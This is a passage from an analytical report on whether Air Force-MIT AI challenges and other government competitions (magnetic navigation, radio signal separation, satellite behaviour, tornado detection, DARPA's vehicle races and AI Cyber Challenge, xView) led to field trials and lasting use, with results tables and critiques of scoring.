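3. A better method gets a field trial. Someone has to turn it into a prototype and pay for the flights.
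4. A successful trial leads to lasting use. This takes a program of record or enough civilian customers.

If each of the four steps succeeded half the time, independently of the others, one challenge in sixteen would lead to lasting use. A challenge mostly affects the first two steps, and making both certain would raise the overall chance only to one in four. The organisers can improve the odds of a trial by involving the people who own the aircraft, but a competition does not create a budget for buying the result.

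### What a magnetic sensor measures

The local variation that a magnetic navigation system has to isolate is called the anomaly, and comes from magnetised rock in the Earth's crust. The sensor's reading mixes it with the other fields in a single number:

reading = | core field + anomaly + aircraft's field |

The bars mean that the fields add up as arrows, with directions, and the sensor measures only the length of the resulting arrow.

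*Signal Enhancement for Magnetic Navigation Challenge Problem* (Gnadt, Belarge and colleagues, 2020) gives the strength of the core field at the Earth's surface as 25,000 to 65,000 nanotesla (nT) and that of the anomaly as usually less than 1,000 nT. The aircraft's own field can be larger than the anomaly. *Airborne Magnetic Anomaly Navigation with Neural-Network-Augmented Online Calibration* (Hager, Nebendahl and colleagues, 2026) reports average interference of about 100 to 1,250 nT for sensors in the cabin of the Ottawa survey aircraft.

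Because the core field is much stronger than the others, the sensor's reading is roughly the core field plus the part of each other field that points the same way. If the core field contributes 54,000 nT, the anomaly 150 nT and the aircraft 1,150 nT, the sensor reads 55,300 nT. Subtracting the core field, using the value from a published global model, leaves 1,300 nT from the anomaly and the aircraft together.

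That number does not separate the rock's contribution from the aircraft's. If the system counts even a tenth of the aircraft's field as part of the anomaly, it will search the map for 265 nT instead of the true 150 nT.

### The classical correction

The standard way to remove the aircraft's field is the Tolles-Lawson model, which dates from a 1950 report by W. E. Tolles and J. D. Lawson. Nielsen (2023), in *Machine Learning for Magnetic Anomaly Navigation*, a talk from the Air Force's graduate school, gives it in this form:

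aircraft's field = P + M × (Earth's field) + S × (rate of change of Earth's field)

P is the permanent magnetism of the aircraft's parts and takes three numbers, one for each direction. M is the temporary magnetism that the Earth's field induces in the aircraft's metal, which varies with the way the aircraft is pointing, and takes six numbers. S covers eddy currents, which flow in the metal when the field through it changes during a turn, and takes nine. The model has 18 unknown numbers in total.

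To find these 18 numbers, a pilot flies high over an area where the anomaly hardly varies. On each of the four compass headings, the aircraft typically makes three rolls, three pitches and three yaws of about 10 degrees. The Earth's field stays nearly constant during these manoeuvres, so changes in the reading that follow the aircraft's movements must come mostly from the aircraft. Software filters out everything else and finds the numbers that best fit what remains. On later flights, it uses them to predict the aircraft's field and subtract it from the reading.

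This works well for a sensor on a three-metre boom behind the tail, but most aircraft cannot carry one in ordinary service. In the cabin, the model's assumptions no longer hold. The model treats permanent magnetism as fixed, although temperature can change it, and leaves out the fields that appear when someone switches on a light or a pump.

These effects exist on the boom too, but they are negligible there because the field from a small source falls with the cube of the distance. A pump that adds 100 nT at one metre adds only 0.1 nT at ten metres.

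Gnadt and colleagues ran the classical correction on the Ottawa data as a baseline. It matched a professional correction on the tail sensor and did fairly well on a sensor on the rear cabin ceiling. Readings from the middle of the cabin and the rear floor were still unsuitable for navigation, and those from just behind the cockpit were worse.

### The Ottawa flights and the two scores

The survey company Sander Geophysics collected the first data in the summer of 2020. Its Cessna carried five sensors for total field strength, one on the tail boom and four in the cabin, and four more sensors that also measured the field's direction. Other instruments recorded currents and voltages in equipment such as the fuel pump, flaps and radio.

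The crew deliberately caused magnetic disturbances by moving the flaps, using the radio, switching the pump on and off, and moving magnetic objects around the cabin, according to the dataset's public record (DAF-MIT AI Accelerator's *DAF-MIT AIA Open Flight Data for Magnetic Navigation Research*). A model can therefore learn that a jump in a particular current goes with a jump in the magnetic reading. The roughly 40 hours of recordings also include flights at different heights and over different areas, and the Accelerator later added data from 2021.

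Entrants had to predict the corrected tail reading from the other sensors. The organisers published most of the data from each flight but withheld some stretches for scoring. They also listed which inputs entrants could use, because some columns in the files came from the tail sensor and would have revealed the answer. Entrants submitted code that the organisers could run unchanged on the withheld stretches.

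The team announced the challenge at JuliaCon 2020, a conference for users of the Julia programming language. It planned to close entries on 28 August 2020 but kept the challenge open through 2023.

The main score was the standard deviation of the error, which measures how much the error varies around its average. If a model's errors are 48, 50 and 52 nT, their standard deviation is only 1.6 nT, even though every prediction is about 50 nT too high. Ignoring a constant error is reasonable here because navigation software can estimate and remove it during the flight.

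A second task was to estimate the aircraft's position, scored by average squared error. Most systems do this with an extended Kalman filter, a program that keeps a running estimate and corrects it with each new measurement. The inertial system gives an approximate position, and the map gives the anomaly expected there. The filter compares the expected reading with the actual one and shifts the position estimate to reduce the difference.

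The same reading error causes a larger position error where the magnetic anomaly changes more slowly with distance. A 4 nT error in a single reading corresponds to 200 metres where the anomaly changes by 20 nT per kilometre, but to 2 kilometres where it changes by 2 nT per kilometre. A filter is much more accurate because it combines thousands of readings, but it still needs a map in which the field varies. Nielsen gives the example of California, where the field varies less near the coast than in the Sierra Nevada.

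Using the tail sensor's reading as the right answer made scoring simple, since no one had to correct for errors in the map or in the aircraft's recorded position. But it makes the method harder to use on other aircraft, because the model needs a clean tail reading to learn from, and a fighter or transport aircraft has no boom to provide one. The organisers mention that the magnetic map could supply the right answers instead, but the map has to be accurate.

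### Results on the challenge data

By 2022 the Accelerator team judged that the best techniques nearly produced a signal fit for navigation. Gnadt (2022) developed the organisers' own models in an MIT doctoral thesis, *Advanced Aeromagnetic Compensation Models for Airborne Magnetic Anomaly Navigation*. Nielsen gives their best cabin result as a standard deviation of 6.32 nT.

The clearest case of an entry improving on the organisers' method came from a team at Arizona State University, which reduced the error to about 4 nT. *Detecting Weak Physical Signal from Noise* (2023) describes the team's method, which combines the classical correction with neural networks that use recent readings as well as the current one. If this figure and the organisers' figure come from the same stretches of flight, the team cut the remaining error by more than a third.

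The Arizona State researchers then wrote *Random forests for detecting weak signals and extracting physical information* (Moradi, Zhai and colleagues, 2024) with Nielsen. The paper estimates that the earlier method's accuracy corresponds to a position error of 10 to 40 metres. The new method, a random forest, averages the answers of many decision trees. With help from the inertial system, it brought the position error below 10 metres without the classical correction.

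That figure needs some caution because the researchers trained the random forest on the aircraft's actual coordinates, and a random forest can only output averages of the answers in its training data. It therefore could not locate an aircraft outside the training area. An air force needs that ability, which a filter with a magnetic map provides.

Earlier methods needed calibration flights or hours of training data for each aircraft. Hager and colleagues, from Airbus and the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, developed a system that can start with no knowledge of the aircraft and learn during the flight. A Kalman filter simultaneously estimates the aircraft's position, the 18 Tolles-Lawson numbers and the settings of a very small neural network. The Tolles-Lawson model handles most of the interference, and the network corrects what is left.

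The table compares this system with an earlier one by Gnadt, which used a calibration flight and 12 hours of flight data for training. The errors are root-mean-square averages over an 87-minute flight from the challenge data.

| Cabin sensor | Average interference before correction, nT | Gnadt, trained beforehand, metres | Hager and colleagues, no prior training, metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front, behind the cockpit | 1,250 | Not in the comparison | 51 |
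| Middle | 1,150 | 32 | 42 |
| Rear floor | 250 | 37 | 37 |
| Rear ceiling | 100 | 18 | 14 |

Without magnetic help, the inertial system was 422 metres off by the end of the flight. For the front sensor, the classical correction alone, also starting from nothing, gave an average error of 107 metres, and the small network roughly halved that. The system needs 50 to 100 kilometres of flight to settle, and during that time the crew would want another source of position to check it against.

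These results also show a weakness in the challenge's main score. Larger networks tended to predict the magnetic reading better but did not consistently improve the position estimate. Hager and colleagues suspect that a larger network starts to absorb the anomaly, or the drift of the inertial system, and so removes information the filter needs. An entrant who tried only to reduce the standard deviation could therefore make the navigation worse. The second task guards against this, but the organisers made it secondary.

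Other researchers have kept using the data. *Physics-Informed Calibration of Aeromagnetic Compensation in Magnetic Navigation Systems* (2024) tests another type of neural network on it, and *Fusion Based Dynamic Platform Magnetic Compensation Beyond the Tolles Lawson Approach* (2026) cites the dataset and the organisers' software.

### Military flight trials

Magnetic navigation had worked in the air before the challenge. In March 2020, DSIAC (2020), a Department of Defense information centre, presented results from two flight tests with errors of tens of metres over several hours. Conditions were ideal because the maps were good, the aircraft flew fairly low and the team had dealt with magnetic interference. *Modelling Aircraft Disturbance Fields for Magnetic Navigation* (Emery, 2020), a thesis from the Air Force's graduate school published the same month, used neural networks to model the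 aircraft's own magnetic field.

The school also had a programme to fly the technology on F-16 fighters, described in GPS World's *US Air Force to explore navigating with magnetism*. Aaron Canciani, the Air Force researcher who had helped establish the modern method, published the results in 2021. Nielsen gives the position error as about 60 metres. That is worse than the best results from the Ottawa data, but measuring a magnetic field is much harder on a fighter than on a survey aircraft.

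The Accelerator ran its own trial in May 2023, on three flights of a C-17 transport aircraft in California. The DAF-MIT AI Accelerator's *MagNav Project Successfully Demonstrates Real-Time Magnetic Navigation* calls it the first real-time demonstration on a Department of Defense aircraft. The team started with models built on earlier C-17 data and finished training the neural network during the flight, in minutes, on an ordinary laptop. The announcement gives no position error and leaves accuracy to a technical report for the government.

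In June 2026 Honeywell Aerospace and the Defense Innovation Unit, the department's office for adopting commercial technology, tested another system on an Embraer 170 passenger jet over the Pacific between Seattle and southern Alaska. Harper (2026) reports in *DIU, Honeywell Aerospace flight-test quantum sensing technology for aircraft navigation* that after 4 hours and 23 minutes without satellite navigation, the system was 89 percent more accurate than traditional backup methods. Pilots saw the results in real time on standard tablets.

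Harper gives no error in metres, so the result is hard to compare with earlier ones. An 89 percent improvement would leave an error of 550 metres if the backup had drifted by 5 kilometres, but only 55 metres if it had drifted by 500 metres. Still, a long flight over open ocean is closer to what the Air Force needs than a survey flight near Ottawa. Honeywell and the Defense Innovation Unit plan to test the system on a C-17 later in 2026.

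That summer Northrop Grumman also flew SandboxAQ's commercial system on Lumberjack, a military drone. According to a company statement in Seapower Magazine's *Northrop Grumman's Lumberjack Proves Quantum-Enabled Flight Capabilities* (2026), the flight took place one month after the company set the goal. D'Urso's *Northrop Grumman and SandboxAQ Explain How Lumberjack Is Preparing for GPS-Denied Operations* (2026) describes it as a test of navigation for autonomous aircraft. All of these flights were tests, so the technology was still at the third step six years after the challenge opened, although several companies were now working on it.

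### How much came from the challenge?

The Accelerator gives the challenge some credit for the C-17 trial. It says contributors around the world, working through the open software library, improved the neural network that removes the aircraft's field. This is plausible, given the Arizona State result, but in its announcement the Accelerator does not name the improvements or say how much accuracy they added.

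Gnadt and colleagues describe the software library differently, writing that Gnadt developed it almost entirely himself, based largely on Canciani's work. The C-17 models also relied on earlier data from that type of aircraft, which the Ottawa dataset could not provide. Most of what the trial needed therefore came from researchers the Air Force was already paying and from its own aircraft.

The later military trials have even weaker links to the challenge. Honeywell's system came from a Defense Innovation Unit programme that began in 2024 and paid for prototypes directly. SandboxAQ flew in 2023 on the same C-17 trips as the Accelerator's trial. It got its place through its research contract and the Accelerator's help in securing flight approval, and did not have to win a competition.

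The challenge's influence on research is easier to see. Airbus and its Norwegian partners could test a new method against Gnadt's on data from the same flight, without hiring a survey aircraft or negotiating for military data. Arizona State could beat the organisers' model and then work with an Air Force researcher. These benefits came mainly from the data, the baseline and the common test, and the Air Force might have gained many of them by publishing the dataset without a competition.

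The government also paid for the challenge's dataset and baseline, so the challenge was itself directly funded work. The useful comparison is therefore between shared data and another contract for the same money. For magnetic navigation, the shared data helped researchers improve and compare methods, while contracts paid for much of the flying. The Accelerator could greatly strengthen its case for the challenge by publishing the C-17 network's accuracy with and without the outside contributions.

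## What have the Air Force and MIT challenges achieved?

Magnetic navigation has progressed further than the Accelerator's other challenges. The others have mostly produced scores on recorded or simulated data, and the organisers mention no field trials for them.

Those accounts call for some caution because the people who ran the challenges wrote them. In their 2025 update, Prothmann and colleagues set out to describe how the challenges "successfully contributed to AI research and applications". They do not report what the challenges cost or compare them with ordinary research grants.

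### Separating radio signals

A radio receiver can usually filter out interference on other frequencies, and one with several antennas can also filter by direction. Neither method helps a single-antenna receiver when another device transmits at the same time on the same frequency. Such interference happens more often as civilian and military systems share crowded parts of the spectrum.

The usual fallback is a matched filter, which looks for the known shape of the wanted signal and treats everything else as random noise. No method does better if the rest is random noise, but another device's transmission has structure that a neural network can learn.

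*RF Challenge* (Lancho, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) describes a public dataset with four types of interference: stray emissions from an unknown device, signals from two commercial wireless devices, and a 5G signal made in a laboratory. The organisers do not know how the signals were generated. They added each type to each of two kinds of wanted signal, which gave eight mixtures. Entrants had to recover the wanted signal and the bits it carried. One score was the bit error rate, the share of bits the receiver gets wrong.

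The best-known result is for 5G interference, when the interference and noise together had about 63 times the power of the wanted signal (a ratio of minus 18 decibels). A neural network got about 1 bit in 1,000 wrong, while the matched filter and a more elaborate classical method each got slightly more than 1 in 10 wrong.

This network was the organisers' own baseline, so the result does not show what the competition added. The MIT team had already found in 2022 that networks do much better at this task if they process long stretches of signal at once. In one design, having the first layer process 101 samples at a time instead of 3 improved performance about tenfold.

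The competition took place at a signal-processing conference in 2024. Only a few entries clearly beat the organisers' networks, and only on some mixtures. One team cut the error rate more than tenfold against one of the commercial devices, but the organisers had accidentally put the same wanted signals in the practice and final tests. The team had trained on the practice signals, which Lancho and colleagues think may explain its result. Another team achieved nearly a tenfold improvement against 5G interference at very low signal levels. No method succeeded against the second commercial device, and the organisers do not know why.

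A working receiver would also have to synchronise with the wanted signal and correct for distortion during transmission, both of which the challenge assumes have already been done. The challenge also uses a separate network for each mixture, which would take up a lot of memory in a real device. *RFSS* (2026), which introduces a newer radio dataset, calls the challenge the most closely related earlier work but criticises it for leaving out signal echoes and simulated hardware faults.

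### Tracking what satellites do

A geostationary satellite stays above the same point on the equator. Gravity from the Sun and Moon, along with the Earth's uneven shape, pulls it away, so its operator regularly fires thrusters to keep it there. A change in this routine may mean the satellite is moving elsewhere or has a fault. Militaries want to know about such changes, as do companies trying to avoid collisions.

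Entrants received each satellite's position at two-hour intervals over six months. They had to mark when its behaviour changed and say whether it was drifting or holding position with chemical thrusters, electric thrusters or both. They did this separately for east-west and north-south movement.

The total prize money was $25,000, with support from the Accelerator, according to MIT News' *MIT ARCLab announces winners of inaugural Prize for AI Innovation in Space*. Siew, Solera and colleagues report in *Satellite Pattern-of-Life Identification Challenge* that 126 teams registered and 35 took an active part, making over 367 submissions. Most submissions beat the organisers' baseline. About three-quarters of participants had never entered an AI challenge before, and more than a third came from industry. Of the Accelerator's contests, this one has the best evidence of bringing new people to a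 defence problem.

The score combined precision, the share of reported changes that were real, with recall, the share of real changes that the model found:

F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

Recall counts for more than precision. A model with 70 percent precision and 90 percent recall scores 0.85, while one with 90 percent precision and 70 percent recall scores 0.73.

The winner was David Baldsiefen of the University of Würzburg, who entered as Hawaii2024. His model scored 0.95 on a partial test with a public leaderboard, but only 0.805 on the full private test. The runner-up scored 0.810 on the full test, but Baldsiefen won because judges' marks for a written report made up a fifth of the final result.

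#### Why the scores fell

The drop is easier to understand from where the satellite tracks came from.

| Set of tracks | Simulated | From detailed US military tracking | From two-line elements | Winner's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1,870 | 30 | 0 | – |
| Partial test | 130 | 32 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Full test | 130 | 76 | 296 | 0.81 |

Two-line elements, a widely available format for satellite orbits, are less precise than the military records and come at longer intervals. The organisers calculated the positions in between, which can blur the small changes that a thruster causes. Entrants had no such tracks to train on, and 98 percent of their training data was simulated.

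None of the finalists reported thinning out the simulated data to make it resemble infrequent observations. Siew and colleagues say this may have contributed to the drop. Their caution is reasonable, because the full test also differed in other ways. For instance, satellites using both kinds of thruster, which are hard to classify, accounted for 13 percent of the labelled behaviour in the private data but 7 percent in the training data.

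Even 0.81 overstates how well the models did on real satellites. The full test included all the tracks from the partial test, so the score on the new tracks alone must have been lower. The finalists found only 53 to 69 percent of the changes in the full test and correctly classified 29 to 42 percent of the behaviour. A model that found 69 percent of the changes with no false alarms would score 0.74, so the published scores must also include something easier to get right. This is probably the label at the start of each track, whose time is already given.

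The contest therefore shows that a high score on simulated data is weak evidence of good performance on real data. A future contest could include some tracks from infrequent observations in the training data, or entrants could themselves degrade the simulated tracks. The organisers deserve credit for holding back the harder tracks, since without them the headline result would have been 0.95.

Researchers in Hong Kong and a company in Chengdu had a similar problem outside the contest. Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2024) report in *Learning Satellite Pattern-of-Life Identification* that one of their earlier methods was accurate in development but failed in practice when the time between observations varied. They then built a different type of model, using similar labels for satellite behaviour.

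#### What the entrants contributed

The most useful ideas from entrants were about preparing the data. The runner-up, a team from Millennial Software Solutions and Indiana University of Pennsylvania, first trained its model on data with a behaviour label at every two-hour step. It then labelled only the steps where the behaviour changed, because a large thruster firing shows up there as a sudden jump in the size of the orbit. On the team's own validation data, false alarms fell from 17,950 to 50.

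Baldsiefen likewise found that the choice and preparation of inputs mattered far more than the exact design of the neural networks. The Accelerator hopes challenges will produce this sort of applied knowledge. The winner's code is public.

The runner-up expects its lessons to help with national defence, but neither it nor the organisers describe a system that is in use. The organisers' later article, *AI Challenge for Satellite Pattern-of-Life Identification* (Siew, Solera and colleagues, 2025), still describes the use of AI to monitor objects in orbit as limited.

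### Storms and tornadoes

The Accelerator's storm dataset supports two tasks besides short-term forecasting. One is to use satellite images and lightning records to estimate what a weather radar would show in places without one, such as over the ocean. This could help airlines and the Air Force. The other is to add detail to coarse weather models. Gadepally and colleagues describe the tasks and cite earlier research on them, but report no entries or scores.

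A newer dataset, TorNet, is for recognising tornadoes in radar data. *A Benchmark Dataset for Tornado Detection and Prediction* (Veillette, Kurdzo and colleagues, 2024) describes its 203,133 samples, taken from American weather radars between 2013 and 2022. About 6.8 percent came from confirmed tornadoes. The team included storms that prompted a tornado warning but produced no tornado, because these are the hardest to tell apart from storms that do produce one.

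The team compared several methods, including the tornado vortex signature, a rule-based program that runs on the national radar network.

| Method | Accuracy | Critical success index | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "no tornado" | 93.7% | 0 | 0.50 |
| Tornado vortex signature | 92.6% | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Random forest | 94.8% | 0.31 | 0.86 |
| Neural network | 95.0% | 0.34 | 0.87 |

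Accuracy is a poor measure for rare events, since a program that never detects a tornado is more accurate than the one in service. The critical success index is more useful. It is the number of correct detections divided by the total of correct detections, misses and false alarms. The area under the curve is roughly the chance that a method rates a random tornado sample above a random sample without one, so guessing gives 0.5.

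The neural network clearly beat the existing program, but the comparison favours the network because its critical success index is the best across all alarm thresholds on the test data, while the existing program had one fixed setting. A random forest using measurements that experts had chosen also achieved most of the improvement. Forecasters already had newer tools than the existing program, such as ProbSevere, which combines radar, satellite and lightning data with weather models.

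Veillette and colleagues also ran the network on complete radar scans from a 2014 outbreak that produced 21 tornadoes. It gave high readings along most of the tornado tracks, but weaker ones for a storm that passed directly over the radar. The network takes only about a second per scan on an ordinary processor, so it should be fast enough for a live trial. False alarms might still prevent one, because tornadoes are much rarer in daily forecasting than in the dataset.

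These results all come from the organisers' own models. Prothmann and colleagues invite others to do better but do not describe any entries.

### Smaller contests and shared data

**Indoor search.** In January 2024, three teams of MIT students trained software to find a target in a virtual copy of a campus building. The simulated robot received low-resolution camera images, depth readings and its own position. It had at most 1,000 steps to get within three metres of the target and see it, and hitting a wall ended the attempt. The winning team found 86 of 100 targets, one more than the runner-up, which could easily be due to chance. The update gives no score for the organisers' baseline and mentions no test on a real robot. The contest seems to have been most useful for teaching students.

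Four early teams worked on the student pilots' simulator recordings. Samuel and colleagues report that the teams' best models separated usable recordings from faulty ones with about 98 percent accuracy. But checking the aircraft's position and roll against simple limits already identified 97.8 percent of the usable recordings and 91.5 percent of the faulty ones. Neither result covers the harder tasks of naming and grading manoeuvres.

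**Network traffic.** This challenge is to summarise internet traffic quickly without revealing who is communicating. Entrants extract the sender's and receiver's addresses from each packet of data, replace them with anonymous codes, and build tables of how much traffic passes between each pair. They then calculate statistics that could help defenders notice an attack.

One team processed about 95 gigabits a second on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuits users can reconfigure. That figure measures speed, not how many attacks the method would catch, and the update does not give the baseline's speed. The update describes two other advances, but at least two of its own authors worked on each.

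**Data centres.** The records from MIT's computing system cover more than two million jobs over about nine months. A workshop on the challenge attracted dozens of participants from universities, government and industry. Dozens of MIT undergraduates also used the data in short courses, where they worked on classifying computing jobs and reducing environmental impact. The update cites four research papers that used the data, but Vijay Gadepally, one of the organisers, is an author of all four. The papers show that the data is useful for research, but they are weak evidence that outsiders have taken it up.

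### How far each challenge got

The table shows the furthest stage the papers document for each challenge. "Better scores" means entrants beat the organisers' baseline, and "reuse" means outsiders used the data for their own research.

| Challenge | Furthest stage documented | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Magnetic navigation | Field trial | Military flights, though most of what they needed came from outside the challenge |
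| Storms | Reuse by outsiders | Veillette and colleagues say that non-specialists contributed new approaches, but name none |
| Satellite behaviour | Better scores | Most submissions beat the baseline |
| Radio signals | Better scores | A few entries beat the baseline on some mixtures |
| Pilot manoeuvres | Entries | Four early teams, mostly sorting usable from faulty recordings |
| Indoor search | Entries | Three MIT student teams |
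| Network traffic | Entries | One fast hardware design, with no baseline speed for comparison |
| Data centres | Entries | Student projects; the cited research papers involve an organiser |
| Tornadoes | Dataset and baseline | The organisers' model beat an existing program on past storms |

None of these papers reports that a weather service, the Space Force or a company has put a challenge result into regular use. It may still have happened, since a company can use public data or code without telling the organisers, and the military may not disclose what it uses. But a programme that wants to show it speeds up transition has good reason to publicise such a case.

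It is also unclear what would have happened without the challenges. In the radio case, the largest documented improvement came from researchers the Air Force was already funding, and the competition added less. There is a stronger case that the satellite contest made a difference, because so many of its entrants were new to AI challenges, though some of them might have worked on the same data without a prize. The organisers could learn more by releasing some datasets with a contest and similar ones without, then counting how many outside groups use each and how many of their methods reach a field trial.

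## What do other government competitions show?

The Air Force and MIT challenges are at most six years old, which is little time for research to reach regular use. Older government competitions have had longer to produce results. The best known, DARPA's driverless vehicle races, led to a commercial taxi service years before they led to a military vehicle.

### The driverless vehicle races

In its defence law for fiscal year 2001, Congress set a goal of making a third of the armed forces' operational ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015. DARPA (2006) told Congress that it had chosen to use its power to award prizes to pursue this goal. It held two races in the desert and a third on the streets of a mock city, where the vehicles had to merge, park and cross intersections among other traffic.

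| Race | Course | Started | Finished | Best result | Prizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2004 | 142 miles of desert | 15 | 0 | About 7.5 miles | $1 million, unclaimed |
| October 2005 | 132 miles of desert | 23 | 5, of which 4 within the ten-hour limit | 6 hours 53 minutes (Stanford) | $2 million |
| November 2007 | About 55 miles of city streets | 11 | 6, of which 4 within the six-hour limit | Just over 4 hours (Carnegie Mellon) | $2 million, $1 million and $500,000 |

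The day after the first race, DARPA announced a second. It received 195 applications, 160 of them from new teams, and narrowed them down with videos, site visits and a week of qualifying runs. It chose a route meant to resemble military resupply missions, with tunnels, loose sand and more than 50 sharp turns, and gave teams the exact route only two hours before the start. All but one of the 23 vehicles went at least as far as the best vehicle had in 2004.

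DARPA spent about $7.8 million on the 2005 race, plus the prize. That was cheap for the government partly because others paid for the vehicles. Teams could not charge their costs to government contracts, so they relied on unpaid work and on sponsors, such as Volkswagen in Stanford's case.

The people who built the vehicles then took their knowledge into companies. Google hired Sebastian Thrun, who had led Stanford's team, and Chris Urmson of Carnegie Mellon in 2009 to start the project that became Waymo, according to the motoring site Car Revs Daily. Urmson later headed Aurora, another driverless vehicle company, New Equipment Digest reports. *DARPA Grand Challenge at 21* (Buntz, 2025) also traces the companies Cruise and Zoox to people from Carnegie Mellon. Argo AI, which Shift Magazine (2019) lists among the start-ups with roots in the races, closed in 2022.

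A competition can produce useful technology even from teams that don't win. Team DAD finished twelfth in 2005, after 26 miles, but it had built one of the most influential pieces of equipment, a rotating lidar that used pulses from 64 lasers to measure distances in every direction. David Hall's company, Velodyne, developed the lidar into a product that became the industry standard and cost $75,000 a unit by 2007.

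Research on driverless vehicles began before the races. SPIE's *DARPA Challenges Drive Dual-Use Innovation* notes that Mercedes had tested a self-driving van on roads in 1986. DARPA (2014) itself wrote that the effect of the races "isn't easy to quantify", but they brought together people who went on to work on the problem for years, and they have direct links to Waymo.

### Thirteen years to a taxi, and longer to a military vehicle

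Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, thirteen years after the last race. For most of that time, Google and its parent company paid for the work without significant income from it. By November 2026, Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

Military use took longer. In 2006 DARPA expected race technology to be used in Future Combat Systems, the Army's plan for a new family of vehicles. The Department of Defense cancelled that programme in 2009, and the armed forces fell far short of the 2015 goal.

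DARPA started again in 2021 with RACER, a programme to develop off-road driving software that can run on many kinds of vehicle. DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026) describes the promise of the original races as "being fulfilled 20 years later". In November 2025 soldiers sent RACER vehicles on long-range reconnaissance during a live training exercise. *USMC awards $20 million contract for first autonomous ground vehicles* (Seck, 2026) reports on a Marine Corps production contract that would be the first of its kind for fully autonomous ground vehicles.

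The military is also bringing the commercial technology back. In May 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit and the Army offered up to $30 million in prizes for "consumer-proven" driverless vehicles to carry people and supplies around bases. Successful companies can then sell vehicles to the department, which has more than 150,000 cars, vans and trucks for non-combat use, according to DIU (2026). Nieberg (2026) reported in November that five entrants had reached the testing stage at bases in Georgia and Texas. In Georgia, human drivers were still at the wheel, collecting mapping data.

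In CSIS's interview *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024), Matt Turek, a deputy office director at DARPA, defended this roundabout path, arguing that the commercial route is sometimes the most efficient way to spread a technology through the Defense Department. A company with other customers can maintain its product, so the military has less trouble funding upkeep. This works for a car on a base but is less useful for a vehicle that has to cross a minefield, because few civilians would buy one.

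### The AI Cyber Challenge

The AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025 with the government's health research agency ARPA-H, had a defensive purpose. Teams built systems that find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help, before an attacker can exploit them. Hospitals and utilities depend on such software, and volunteers maintain much of it.

The organisers planted flaws in copies of real programs. Zhang, Park and colleagues explain in *SoK* (2026) that a system could earn up to 2 points for demonstrating a flaw and up to 6 for repairing it, because a repair is worth more to a developer. The points fell by half as the deadline approached, and a high share of wrong submissions reduced a system's total score.

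Seven of 42 teams reached the final, and DARPA awarded each $2 million (DARPA, 2024). The top three then won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million, bringing total prizes to more than $29 million, according to DARPA. Each finalist also had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for commercial language models.

| Share of planted flaws | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
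| Found | 37% | 86% (54 of 63) |
| Repaired | 25% | 68% (43 of 63) |

The figures come from DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) and combine all the teams' results, so no single system did this well. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. The two rounds used different tasks and rules, and commercial language models improved in the year between them, so the increase cannot all be attributed to the competition.

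Zhang and colleagues, some of whom work at the winning team's main university (Georgia Tech), found that reliability mattered more than advanced methods. Established techniques, used alone in a laboratory, could demonstrate or repair about half of the planted flaws. A system that did only this, but reliably for all 143 hours, would have finished in the top three. Some systems stopped partway through, and others ran out of disk space on large programs.

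#### What happened afterwards

Four of the seven systems were open source by the day of the announcement, and DARPA promised the rest within weeks. It also set aside $1.4 million for finalists who used their systems on important real software. By March 2026 the finalists had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, and earned $830,000 of that money, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

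The teams first had to change their systems. A contest entry only has to satisfy a scoring program, but a developer needs a readable report. The systems also had to handle naturally occurring flaws and a wider range of software.

Some of the knowledge spread when people changed jobs, as it had after the vehicle races. Several members of the winning team joined Microsoft and used what they had learned to build an in-house system. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) credits the system with helping researchers find 16 new flaws in Windows. In *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (2026), Wolf and Cochran report that in a later pilot, GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of the system's raw findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects.

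Operators of critical infrastructure have been slower to adopt the technology. Theori, which came third, told Cybersecurity Dive it had signed agreements with "fewer than five" of them. Some did not understand how the systems would work on their equipment, and others could not get permission to use them. Trail of Bits, the runner-up, has had more success working with the Department of Health and Human Services to look for flaws in medical devices.

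In September 2026, DARPA also selected Theori's subsidiary Xint to examine messaging applications used across the Department of Defense, according to the company statement *DARPA Selects Xint.io to Research Source Code Vulnerabilities in Critical Messaging Applications* (Business Wire, 2026). This follow-up is another research project, so it does not yet amount to lasting use.

Even so, repairs reached widely used software within months, while driverless taxis took more than a decade. A software project can accept a repair without building a factory or getting a road permit. Although the finalists' code is free, their systems ran on large cloud clusters, which a small group of volunteers cannot afford. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future contests include a track with limited resources and involve developers in planning for adoption from the start.

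### Satellite images after disasters

The Defense Innovation Unit's xView contests are closer in form to the Accelerator's challenges, because entrants worked on a fixed set of recorded data. In the first contest, in 2018, entrants wrote software to recognise 60 kinds of object in satellite images. In the third, in 2021, they used radar images to find ships that might be fishing illegally.

The second contest, in 2019, was about assessing building damage after disasters. Emergency planners need to know quickly which buildings are still standing, and analysts traditionally compare images by eye. *xBD* (Gupta, Hosfelt and colleagues, 2019) describes the dataset, which contains pairs of images from before and after earthquakes, floods, fires and other disasters, with more than 850,000 building outlines. Software had to find each building and classify its damage in one of four categories, from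 undamaged to destroyed.

Finding buildings counted for 30 percent of the score and grading the damage for 70 percent. The damage score was a harmonic mean over the four categories, so a poor result in any one of them lowered it sharply. If a model scores 0.9 on three categories and 0.1 on the fourth, its ordinary average is 0.70, but its harmonic mean is only 0.30. The harmonic mean matters because most buildings in the images are undamaged, and a model could otherwise score well by grading mainly those correctly.

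The Defense Innovation Unit published the code of leading entries, and work continued after the contest. Ryan-Mosley (2023) reported in MIT Technology Review's *How AI can actually be helpful in disaster response* that search teams used the resulting tool after that year's earthquake in Turkey. Gupta, one of the tool's developers, said it had pointed rescuers to damaged areas they did not know about. This is better evidence of use than any of the Accelerator's contests has produced, although it comes from a developer. The tool needs clear daylight images, and because they are taken from above, it can miss a building whose walls have failed under an intact roof.

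### Shared tests for speech and language

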